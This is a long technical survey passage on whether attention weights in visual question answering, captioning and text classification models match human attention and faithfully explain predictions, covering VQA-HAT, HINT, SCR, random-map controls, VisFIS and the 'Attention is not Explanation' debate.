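Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed online workers a blurred photograph and a question from the first VQA dataset. The workers rubbed the mouse over the photograph to gradually sharpen the parts that helped to answer the question. The sharpened area serves as a human attention map. The resulting collection, VQA-HAT, has 58,475 maps for training questions and 1,374 for validation questions.

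Das and colleagues first tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers had to find the answer themselves, and they often stopped too early. Asked how many players were visible, a worker might sharpen two, answer "2" and never discover a third. In the second, workers received the answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while leaving the picture clear enough for someone else to answer from. The third also showed them the original photograph. Das and colleagues then gave the partly sharpened pictures to other people, who answered correctly 75.2% of the time with pictures from the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third, compared with 80.0% for the original photographs. The team therefore used the second version.

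The maps in VQA-HAT record what people thought someone else would need to see, which is not quite the same as where they looked themselves. The maps nearly pass a sufficiency test, at least for human viewers, who answered almost as well from the sharpened areas as from the whole photograph.

### Rank correlation and the centre of the picture

To compare two maps, Das and colleagues shrank both to 14 by 14 cells, ranked the 196 cells of each map by brightness and computed the correlation between the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$, and $n$ is the number of cells, the rank correlation without ties is

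$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a person ranks four cells 1, 2, 3, 4 and a model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. If the model had reversed the person's order, the correlation would be −1.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the weights. Highly selective weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 therefore have the same ranking as almost even weights of 0.340, 0.335 and 0.325. The measure also gives the order of background cells as much influence as the order of the brightest ones. Human maps contain many untouched cells with equal values, and Das and colleagues broke these ties with tiny random numbers, which makes a perfect score practically impossible. The correlation between two people's maps, 0.623, is therefore a better reference point than 1.

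The table gives the average correlations with human maps for two VQA models of the time and for a saliency model, which predicts where people look when they view a picture for three seconds without being asked a question. The right-hand column uses only the human maps that did not favour the centre of the picture.

| Map compared with a human map | All human maps | Human maps that do not favour the centre |
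|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical co-attention, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model without the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Artificial map, brightest in the centre | 0.458 | not reported |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not reported |

In the first column, the saliency model's maps match human attention almost twice as well as the VQA models' maps do, even though the saliency model isn't given the question. Much of this comes from centre bias. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and the question writers mostly asked about it. An artificial map that was bright in the centre of every picture reached 0.458, well above either VQA model, without using the picture or the question. Its correlation with the saliency maps was 0.877.

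When Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the central map, the order reversed, with the best VQA map scoring 0.114 and the saliency model −0.063. The VQA models' attention therefore contained some information about the question that a preference for the centre could not provide. But 0.114 is a weak correlation, and the selection put the saliency model at a disadvantage, because a map that favours the centre will match poorly with human maps chosen because they show attention elsewhere.

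Both VQA models used grid features and predate the Up-Down model, so these figures do not measure how well attention over proposed boxes matches human attention.

### Eye movements and models of 2026

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, used an eye tracker instead of a blurred picture to record where 49 people looked in 200 photographs as they described either the scene or what someone in it was paying attention to. They then trained four captioning models on the same data. Each model paired a convolutional network or a transformer for the image with an LSTM or a transformer for the text.

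The average correlation between two individuals was 0.272 when they described someone's attention and 0.248 when they described the scene. These figures are much lower than the 0.623 in VQA-HAT because the tasks and maps differ, so the team reported each model's score as a percentage of the agreement between people. The LSTM captioners reached 81% to 89% of that agreement, and the transformer captioners reached 47% to 74%.

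However, the captioners that agreed best with people spread their attention almost evenly over the image. Christian and colleagues measured the spread of each map by its entropy, which they converted into an effective number of image cells. People's gaze covered about 18 or 26 of 196 cells, depending on the task, while the LSTM captioners' attention covered about 195. Each map was an average over all the words of a caption, so the weights for single words may have been somewhat more selective. Still, weights this uniform give nearly the same result as a plain average of the cells. Rank correlation does not reflect this because it ignores the size of the differences between weights, so a captioner can agree closely with people even when its attention weights have almost no effect.

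Centre bias also remains a problem. For people describing the scene, the average gaze map from the other photographs reached 94% of human agreement, more than any of the four captioners. Christian and colleagues corrected for this with a partial correlation, which measures the agreement that remains after accounting for that average map. With this correction, the best captioner fell from 89% to 54% of human agreement on scene descriptions. Molmo 7B-D, a large public VLM, fell only from 94% to 89%, while Qwen3.5 9B fell from 66% to 32%.

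For each of the two large VLMs, the results describe a single attention head. Molmo has 784 heads, and the team chose the one that best matched people's gaze. They selected it on some images and scored it on others, so the match is not due to chance, but it only shows that Molmo contains a head with human-like attention. Molmo's answer may depend mostly on other heads.

A VLM can also be prompted for the coordinates of relevant places in an image. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) compares such points with human gaze on 4,887 photographs, using Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model had to give the places it would examine, either to find an object such as a stop sign or to remember the scene. When the object was present, maps of these points correlated with the gaze of people searching for it at 0.73 for Qwen and 0.70 for Gemma, but with the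 gaze of people memorising the scene at only 0.15 and 0.16. When the object was absent, the correlations with searchers' gaze were 0.45 and 0.40. These are ordinary correlations of smoothed maps, so they are not comparable with the rank correlations above.

Zhang also built maps from the models' attention weights, but these matched people less well than the written coordinates did. To prepare the weights, Zhang chose layers that matched human gaze on 54 trial images, subtracted the attention from other words in the prompt, and blanked out two corners that contained attention sinks (tokens that draw much attention although their content is irrelevant).

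The points Qwen writes are not a record of a search either. When an object was missing, Qwen often wrote that it was absent before listing places where it might have been. People have to move their eyes around before they can conclude that an object is absent. Zhang therefore warns that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism.

### HINT

If a model's attention differs from people's, one remedy is to train the model on human attention maps. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with a method called HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning). They took a trained Up-Down model and trained it further to rank the proposed boxes as people did.

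A VQA-HAT map covers pixels, so each box first needs a human score. Let $E_{\text{in}}$ be the average brightness of the human map inside box $k$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ the average outside it. The score is

$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

If the average is 0.6 inside the box and 0.2 outside, the box scores 0.75. A box that is as bright on average as the rest of the picture scores 0.5.

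For the model's own ranking, Selvaraju and colleagues used gradients instead of attention weights. Let $o$ be the score of the correct answer and $v_{k,1}, v_{k,2}, \dots$ the numbers in the feature vector of box $k$. The importance of the box is

$$g_k = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial v_{k,i}}$$

This measures how fast the answer's score rises if every number in the vector increases by the same tiny amount. Because it describes only small changes, it may not match the effect of removing the box. Positive and negative gradients within one box can also cancel out.

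HINT then finds every pair of boxes that the model and the human map put in opposite orders. If $M$ is the set of these pairs, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(j,k) \in M} |g_j - g_k| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for wrong answers and $\lambda$ is 10 for VQA. Suppose the question is whether a man is holding a racket, and the human map ranks the racket first, the man second and a fence third. If the model's importances are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, only the racket and the man are in the wrong order, and the pair adds 0.3 to the loss. Training can lower this part of the loss by making the answer more sensitive to the racket or less sensitive to the man.

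Selvaraju and colleagues had human attention maps for 40,554 image-question pairs, about 6% of the dataset. Training with these maps raised accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73% on VQA-CP, where the common answers differ between the training and test sets. Even a quarter of the maps raised it by about five points. On the ordinary VQA v2.0 data, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.85% to 63.38%.

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the same ranking loss directly to the attention weights, which left accuracy on VQA-CP at 39.37%, slightly below the original model. They explain that this can move the weights onto the right boxes while the later layers still don't use what is in them. But the gradients depend on every layer between the boxes and the answer, so a loss on the gradients can change all of those layers.

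HINT raised the rank correlation between the model's gradients and the human maps from −0.09 to 0.18, so agreement with people remained low. Higher agreement did not always come with better performance. In a version of HINT for captioning, the correlation with the outlines of the named objects rose from 0.008 to 0.17 on a test with unfamiliar combinations of objects, and the CIDEr score rose from 0.90 to 0.92. On the standard captioning data, CIDEr fell from 1.06 to 1.04.

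### Self-critical reasoning

HINT uses only the correct answer. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, describe a failure that this can miss. Asked what a man was eating, an Up-Down model answered "hot dog", which was much more common in training than the correct answer, "banana". The banana in his hand was the most influential region for both answers, so a map for either would look sensible.

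Their method, SCR (self-critical reasoning), starts from a set $I$ of six boxes that probably include the important object. Let $S(a, k)$ be the gradient importance of box $k$ for answer $a$, computed as in HINT but from the answer's probability, and let $a^*$ be the correct answer. The first loss is

$$L_{\text{infl}} = \min_{k \in I} \sum_{j \notin I} \max\big(S(a^*, j) - S(a^*, k),\, 0\big)$$

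It is zero as soon as one box in the set is at least as important for the correct answer as every box outside it. SCR therefore does not need a full human ranking. Let $k^*$ be the box that gives this minimum, and let $B$ contain up to five wrong answers that the model currently prefers to the correct one. The second loss is

$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a \in B} w(a)\,\big(S(a, k^*) - S(a^*, k^*)\big)$$

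In the example, it makes "hot dog" less sensitive to the banana and "banana" more sensitive. The factor $w(a)$ is small for a wrong answer that means nearly the same as the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow".

Wu and Mooney chose the six boxes in three ways. With VQA-HAT maps, which by their count cover about 9% of VQA-CP, accuracy on the VQA-CP test was 49.17%, compared with 39.7% for the original model. With people's written explanations, it was 49.45%. When a program picked boxes whose labels resembled nouns in the question and answer, accuracy was 48.47%. Human explanations therefore accounted for at most one point of the gain of almost ten points.

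SCR also reduced the type of error it was designed to address, in which the model gives a wrong answer that is more sensitive to the key box than the correct answer is. With the VQA-HAT maps, the share of test questions with this error fell from 35.5% to 20.4%. Some of this fall follows from the higher accuracy alone, since a question the model answers correctly cannot count as an error.

### The same gain from random maps

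HINT and SCR seemed to show that models answer better once they rely on the regions that people find important. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this by giving the methods useless maps. They tried random scores and also inverted the human scores, replacing $s_k$ with $1 - s_k$, so that the least important regions became the most important. The table shows their results on VQA-CP, with accuracies averaged over five runs. The last column is the rank correlation between the model's gradients and the human scores, which come from VQA-HAT for HINT and from written explanations for SCR.

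| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Yes/no questions | Other open questions | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down alone | 84.0% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 47.2% | 0.011 |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9% | 48.2% | 65.2% | 47.5% | 0.102 |
| HINT, inverted maps | 71.2% | 48.0% | 67.2% | 47.1% | −0.005 |
| HINT, random scores | 72.0% | 48.1% | 66.9% | 46.9% | 0.051 |
| SCR, human explanations | 75.9% | 49.1% | 70.3% | 48.0% | 0.034 |
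| SCR, inverted scores | 75.7% | 49.2% | 73.4% | 46.4% | 0.058 |
| SCR, random scores | 70.0% | 49.1% | 74.7% | 45.1% | −0.025 |
| No maps, answers pushed to zero | 78.0% | 48.9% | 69.8% | 47.8% | −0.105 |

Each method improves test accuracy over the original model by eight or nine points, and its results with human, inverted and random scores differ by at most 0.2 points. Drawing new random scores in every pass through the data made no difference either. Shrestha and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the variants of a method. The HINT model with human maps and each of the other HINT variants were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

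Most of the gain came from yes/no questions. HINT with human maps gained 24 points on these and only 0.3 on other open questions. "No" is more common than "yes" in the VQA-CP training data but less common in the test data, so a model that has learned to favour "no" will improve on the test if anything weakens that bias. Training accuracy fell by about ten points, which fits Shrestha and colleagues' explanation that the extra training weakened the models' bias towards common answers.

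They tested this account with a method that uses no maps at all. It adds a second loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether or not the answer is correct:

$$L = \text{BCE}(p, s) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}(p, 0)$$

BCE is the usual VQA loss, $p$ is the model's score for an answer, and $s$ is the correct value of that score. For a single answer, this sum is smallest at $p = s/(1+\lambda)$, which is half the correct value when $\lambda = 1$. Halving all the scores would not change which answer scores highest, so the gain presumably comes from disturbing the trained network. This method reached 48.9% when applied to only 1% of the training data.

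The human maps did have some effect. With them, HINT had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.102, although this closer agreement was not what raised the accuracy. SCR had the same total accuracy with human explanations as with random scores, but human explanations did better on other open questions (48.0% against 45.1%) and worse on yes/no questions. On the ordinary VQA v2.0 data, every version of HINT lowered accuracy, though human maps lowered it less than random scores did, from 64.4% to 61.3% rather than 59.5%. Selvaraju and colleagues had found a small gain on these data, but they had also continued training on the questions without human maps.

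Shrestha and colleagues also checked how often a correct answer was based on a relevant region. They counted an answer as properly grounded if the box with the highest gradient importance was among the three that people found most relevant. Even when trained on human maps, HINT properly grounded only 29.76% of its correct answers, and SCR only 19.78%. Models trained on inverted and random maps correctly answered "yes" to "Is this food sweet?", although the regions their answers were most sensitive to contained no food.

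### A method that needs the real maps

The random-map result shows that the gains of HINT and SCR on VQA-CP did not require human maps. Another method might still make better use of them. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) tried to develop such a method in *VisFIS* and used the random-map test as a control.

VisFIS trains the model on both original and altered inputs. The model has to give the correct answer when only the important boxes remain, and to spread its probability evenly over all answers when only unimportant boxes remain. Another loss pushes the gradient importance of unimportant boxes towards zero, and a fourth aligns the importance scores of all boxes with the human ones. The first two requirements act directly on the answers, so the model cannot satisfy them just by producing a better-looking map.

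The table gives accuracies for the Up-Down model on test sets whose answer frequencies differ from those in the training data. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known exactly. GQA has photographs and automatically generated questions, with the relevant objects marked. On VQA-HAT, Ying and colleagues left out yes/no and number questions, so the gain could not come from a reversed preference for "no".

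| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down alone | 36.80% | 31.80% | 28.76% |
| Random boxes hidden, no human maps | 39.08% | 31.65% | 29.34% |
| HINT | 37.96% | 31.99% | 27.38% |
| SCR | 37.31% | 31.61% | 28.26% |
| VisFIS | 43.78% | 34.88% | 31.21% |
| VisFIS with random importance scores | 33.28% | 29.93% | 27.51% |

HINT and SCR did not significantly beat the better of the two baselines on any of these test sets, which supports the conclusion of Shrestha and colleagues. VisFIS beat it significantly on all three. When random scores replaced the human annotations, VisFIS fell below the original model, so the annotations caused its gain. The gain was seven points on artificial scenes but only two or three on photographs. For the transformer LXMERT, it was about one point on the artificial scenes.

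Better accuracy again did not require closer agreement with people. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between model and human importance scores was 0.29 for the original model and 0.23 for VisFIS. Training only to match the human scores raised it to 0.37, but the resulting model was two points less accurate than VisFIS on the shifted test.

Ying and colleagues then asked when a human-like explanation indicates a correct answer. They used deletion tests to group about four million predictions on CLEVR-XAI by how faithful the importance scores were. For the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation closely matched the human one, and about 12.5% of the time when it matched least. For unfaithful explanations, resemblance to the human one had essentially no relation to whether the answer was right, so a sensible-looking map is evidence for an answer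 only if it also reflects what determined that answer.

### Measuring reliance on the right region

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, measure reliance without using an attention map. They run the model three times on each question, with all the boxes, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. The annotations in GQA determine which boxes are relevant. If the three answers are $a_{\text{all}}$, $a_{\text{rel}}$ and $a_{\text{irrel}}$, the model counts as well grounded on that question when

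$$a_{\text{all}} = a_{\text{rel}} \quad \text{and} \quad a_{\text{all}} \neq a_{\text{irrel}}$$

For a question about the colour of a hydrant, the model's answer must stay the same when only the hydrant's boxes are kept and change when those boxes are removed. The second condition is needed because a model that ignores the image would always pass the first. The answer need not be correct, since a model can depend on the right object and misjudge its colour.

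| Model | Accuracy on GQA | Well-grounded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 55.53% | 25.44% |
| Up-Down with HINT | 55.56% | 26.03% |
| Up-Down with VisFIS | 57.09% | 32.58% |
| Up-Down with VinVL features | 65.22% | 33.19% |
| OSCAR+ (transformer, VinVL features) | 70.52% | 26.37% |
| VLR (explicit reasoning steps) | 57.25% | 36.23% |

HINT raised the share of well-grounded questions by only 0.6 points, so it barely changed what the model's answers depended on. VisFIS raised the share by seven points. The most accurate model in the table, OSCAR+, was hardly better grounded than the original Up-Down model. Features from the stronger VinVL detector appear to have helped the Up-Down model as much as VisFIS did, but Reich and colleagues caution that the measure may not be comparable between detectors because they propose different boxes.

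Given only irrelevant boxes, the Up-Down model still answered 44.32% of the questions correctly, compared with 57.99% with all the boxes. Just over a quarter of its correct answers were well grounded. The measure may wrongly count some of the others as badly grounded. For example, if a photograph shows several players in the same jersey and the annotations mark only one, the model can still read the colour from the others.

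Grounding is more closely tied to accuracy when the usual answers change. On a version of GQA with shifted answer frequencies, the Up-Down model answered about 44% of well-grounded questions correctly, compared with 30% of the others. On a test with the same answer frequencies as in training, it answered about 57% and 53% correctly. Even so, a grounding score may not help predict how well a whole model will handle new data. Ying and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on shifted data with a correlation of 0.863, and adding three measures of correct reasoning did not improve the prediction.

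Reich and colleagues chose deletion partly because researchers disagree about which importance scores to trust. Selvaraju and colleagues had found that gradients matched the effect of masking a box much better than attention weights did. But Reich and colleagues report that Ying and colleagues found attention weights and the removal of single boxes to be the most faithful methods for the Up-Down model on GQA, with gradients doing worse. The datasets and tests differ, so the ranking of attention and gradients probably does not carry over between settings. The disagreement also means that HINT and SCR may have trained a quantity that did not measure reliance very well.

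All these methods assume that the detector has captured the relevant object. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the features often lack the annotated content. If the detector has missed the hydrant or encoded it as something else, training the model to rely on the hydrant's box teaches it nothing useful, and testing whether it relies on that box is misleading. When Reich and Schultz corrected the test conditions, they found that grounding methods could be much more effective. Missing objects may account for some of the weak results of human maps, but not for the gain on VQA-CP, since random scores produced that gain with the same features.

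## "Attention is not Explanation" and the replies

Studies of the Up-Down model disagree about whether attention weights or gradients better measure a box's importance. The same problem had already come up for text models in 2019, when Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights mostly fail to explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year that Jain and Wallace's experiments did not establish this. Both papers used networks with a single attention layer, like the Up-Down question-answering model, so much of the argument is relevant to attention over object proposals.

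### Words in place of boxes

In the main networks of Jain and Wallace, a bidirectional LSTM processes a text from both ends and turns its $T$ words into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. An attention layer computes a weight for each vector, and an output layer with learned parameters $\theta$ turns the weighted average into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

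If region features replaced the $h_t$, this would be a simple model of an image. But each $h_t$ can contain information from every word in the text, whereas a region feature describes one box and some of its surroundings. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained networks without the LSTM, in which each vector depends on a single word.

"Attention is not Explanation" uses ten datasets. Seven require a choice between two classes, such as whether a film review is positive, whether a newsgroup post is about hockey or baseball, or whether a hospital's discharge summary has the code for diabetes. The other three contain, respectively, questions about news articles, questions about short invented stories, and pairs of sentences where the model must judge whether the second follows from the first.

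### Agreement with gradients and deletions

If the words with large weights are responsible for a prediction, attention should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared it with two. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out effect is the change in the output when the word is deleted. They measured this change by the total variation distance:

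$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j} |\hat{y}_{1j} - \hat{y}_{2j}|$$

With two classes, this is simply the change in probability. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the distance is 0.2.

They compared two rankings of the words using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two rankings that agree on 75% of pairs and disagree on the rest have a τ of 0.5. The table gives the average τ for each of five datasets. Where it shows a range, the range covers the two predicted classes.

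| Dataset | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | No LSTM: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Invented stories (bAbI, task 2) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

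With the LSTM, the agreement is weak on every dataset and almost absent for the sports posts, but it is much stronger when the LSTM is removed. Jain and Wallace suspect that the weak agreement comes from computing weights for vectors that depend on the whole text and then displaying those weights on single words.

"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that neither gradients nor deletions are a ground truth, and that the many irrelevant words in a text may add noise to τ. But that noise should affect every comparison, and gradients generally agreed with leave-one-out effects much better than attention did.

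### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace then kept each text's vectors fixed and changed only the weights. In the permutation test, they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For the hostile review with the word "waste," the median change was 0.006. Many other predictions also barely changed, even when a single word had most of the original weight.

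The diabetes data were an exception, because shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot when the model had predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so the prediction depends heavily on the weight they receive.

Shuffling finds alternative weights by luck, so they also searched for them directly. The search looks for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ that differ as much as possible from the original $\alpha$ but leave the output almost unchanged:

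$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \ \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(x, \tilde{\alpha}),\, \hat{y}(x, \alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both sets of weights with their midpoint $m_t = (\alpha_t + \tilde{\alpha}_t)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_t \tilde{\alpha}_t \log \frac{\tilde{\alpha}_t}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_t \alpha_t \log \frac{\alpha_t}{m_t}$$

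The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. The full search looks for several alternative sets of weights at once and also favours those that differ from one another. For many texts in every dataset, it found alternatives close to the maximum of 0.69. Positive diabetes cases were again the exception.

The three-region example from the question-answering model shows why such a search can succeed. Regions A, B and C had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and values of 0.5, 4 and 1, which gave the answer a score of 1.40. Weights of 0, 0.13 and 0.87 give the same score, even though A drops from two-thirds of the weight to none and C now has most of it. In general, $T$ weights must sum to one, and fixing one linear score adds a second condition, which leaves $T - 2$ independent ways to change them. An average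 IMDB review has 179 words, so the search can change the weights in about 177 independent ways.

### Removing weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero instead of moving them to other words. They rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their networks sorted texts into five or ten classes, such as star ratings or topics. Some networks computed attention weights only for words, and others did so first for words and then for sentences. The test always used the last attention layer.

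In the recurrent networks with sentence weights, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the predicted topic for about 9% of texts from Yahoo Answers, compared with about 2% for removing another sentence at random. So the weights contained some information about each sentence's importance. But across the four datasets, the prediction stayed the same after either removal for 84% to 90% of texts. One reason may be that several sentences in a text can each reveal its topic, for example in a post about sports.

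To allow for such repetition, Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared this order with a random order, with ranking by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and with ranking by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

The attention ranking usually needed fewer removals than a random order, but often more than the gradient ranking. In ten of the 16 networks with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification (2021)* also reports that attention weights combined with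 their gradients predict word importance better than the weights alone.

In the three-region example, a rival answer scored 1.17. Removing regions in order of attention weight removes A and then B, but the original answer still wins by 1 to 0.5 with only C left. The gradient ranking starts with B, because B favours the original answer most, and removing B makes the rival win immediately.

Serrano and Smith erased whole vectors at the attention layer, so their test does not depend on whether a vector represents the word at its position. Even so, attention often ranked the vectors' importance poorly. The prediction flipped after fewer removals when each vector depended only on nearby words, so the mixing of words still affected the results. Without any mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, though ranking by the product of the two still often flipped the prediction with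 the fewest removals. All these tests measure how much an item matters, and *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test (2022)* objects that they ignore whether the item supports or opposes the prediction.

### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but criticized the alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with its other layers. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and searched for alternatives separately for each text, so they did not show that any single trained model would produce all the alternative weights. They had conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

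This is a good objection to treating the alternative map as one the network might equally well have produced, but a weaker objection to the intervention itself. Covering part of a photograph also creates an input the network would not normally receive, yet it can still help show what the output depends on.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using LSTM classifiers for six of the datasets. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of positive texts a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

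For the uniform baseline, they trained the same network with equal weights for all words. The F1 score for classifying posts as hockey or baseball fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, and the score for another news dataset rose only from 0.960 to 0.964 when attention was learned. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and left both datasets out of the remaining tests. Jain and Wallace had also found some of their lowest correlations on the sports posts, so part of the original evidence came from a task where learned attention barely improved the score. Average CIDEr scores for captioning also changed little without attention weights.

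They next trained eight copies of each network from different random starting values to see how much attention maps vary without an adversary. The maps stayed similar on short film-review sentences (SST) but varied considerably on texts without a diabetes code, so the very different maps that Jain and Wallace had found for those texts were less remarkable.

The third test gives the LSTM's learned attention weights to a simpler network, which processes each word separately and must use those weights. The table compares the simpler network's F1 scores for several sets of weights with those of the LSTM classifiers. The adversarial weights in the last column come from the fourth test.

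| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, own weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
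| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights contain useful information about which words matter for the task. But this information does not necessarily describe how the LSTM reached its prediction. The LSTM also computes each weight from a vector that can reflect the whole text, so the weights may carry information about its prediction.

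For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial model. It had to copy the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. If $a$ marks the adversary and $b$ the original, the loss for one text is

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b), \qquad \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b) = \sum_t \alpha_{a,t} \log \frac{\alpha_{a,t}}{\alpha_{b,t}}$$

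A larger $\lambda$ pushes the adversary's weights further from the original model's. One adversary for IMDB reached an average JSD of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. For diabetes, an adversary with a JSD of 0.646 had an F1 score of 0.690, down from 0.775. So one model can consistently produce very different maps, but on some tasks its accuracy falls. These maps usually differed less from the originals than those from the search on single texts, and the simple network performed poorly when guided by them on every dataset except anemia.

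This test replaces the whole network, so both the adversary's vectors and its weights can differ from the original's. Two networks can make the same prediction for different reasons, and each attention map could then correctly explain its own network. The adversary still shows that good predictions alone do not guarantee a particular attention map.

### An explanation or the explanation

Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the review's score. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation," and that a second explanation does not make the first false.

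Whether an explanation must be unique depends on what it is meant to show. Suppose a model answers that a photograph contains people while attending to one of the two people in it. Either person is sufficient evidence for the answer, so an explanation that cites the first only as sufficient evidence is not wrong just because another could cite the second. But if the explanation is that the answer would have been different without attention to the first person, it is false when the model gives the same answer after its attention moves to the second.

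The word "was" also differs from a second person because it indicates nothing about a film's quality without the information mixed in from other words. The weight can therefore be correct as the vector's share of the average even when the highlighted word misleads the reader.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace allow that an explanation might be acceptable if it is sufficient but not exhaustive, although they think a model should highlight all plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that if explanation means understanding how inputs lead to outputs, then getting the same prediction from very different attention weights is a problem. They add that if an explanation only has to be plausible, it doesn't need to be unique, but people have to judge whether it is plausible.

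Researchers still use the reply to defend attention maps. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting (2025)* repeats the distinction between "an" explanation and "the" explanation for a model that predicts which laws apply to a case. It also removes the sentences with the highest weights and checks how the predictions change. A test like this is necessary because the argument that explanations need not be unique only shows that an attention map could be one of several explanations, not that it is one.

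### When changing the weights matters

Tutek and Šnajder explain why the attention weights in LSTM classifiers are so easy to change without changing the prediction. The output layer is linear, so the score, before it is converted to a probability, is a weighted average of the scores that each vector would produce alone. If all these scores are equal, the weights make no difference.

On AG News, which contains articles about business or world affairs, they found something close to this. When the classifier was right, a single word's vector gave an average probability of 0.887. They then trained a version with a penalty for vectors that moved too far from the original word vectors:

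$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

Here $e_t$ is the vector for word $t$ before the LSTM processes it, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average probability fell to 0.615. Shuffling the weights now lowered F1 by 14.6 points instead of 3.9, while the score with the learned weights fell only from 95.9 to 95.0. Less mixing therefore made the prediction more dependent on the weights. Tutek and Šnajder do not claim that this is enough to make the weights a faithful explanation.

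Whether attention can serve as an explanation also depends on the task. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) compared classifiers for single texts with models that also receive a second text, such as a question. Shuffling the attention weights lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 10.7 points on single texts and by 27.6 to 68.8 points on pairs. They concluded that attention can be interpreted when the weights depend on two inputs and are essential to the prediction.

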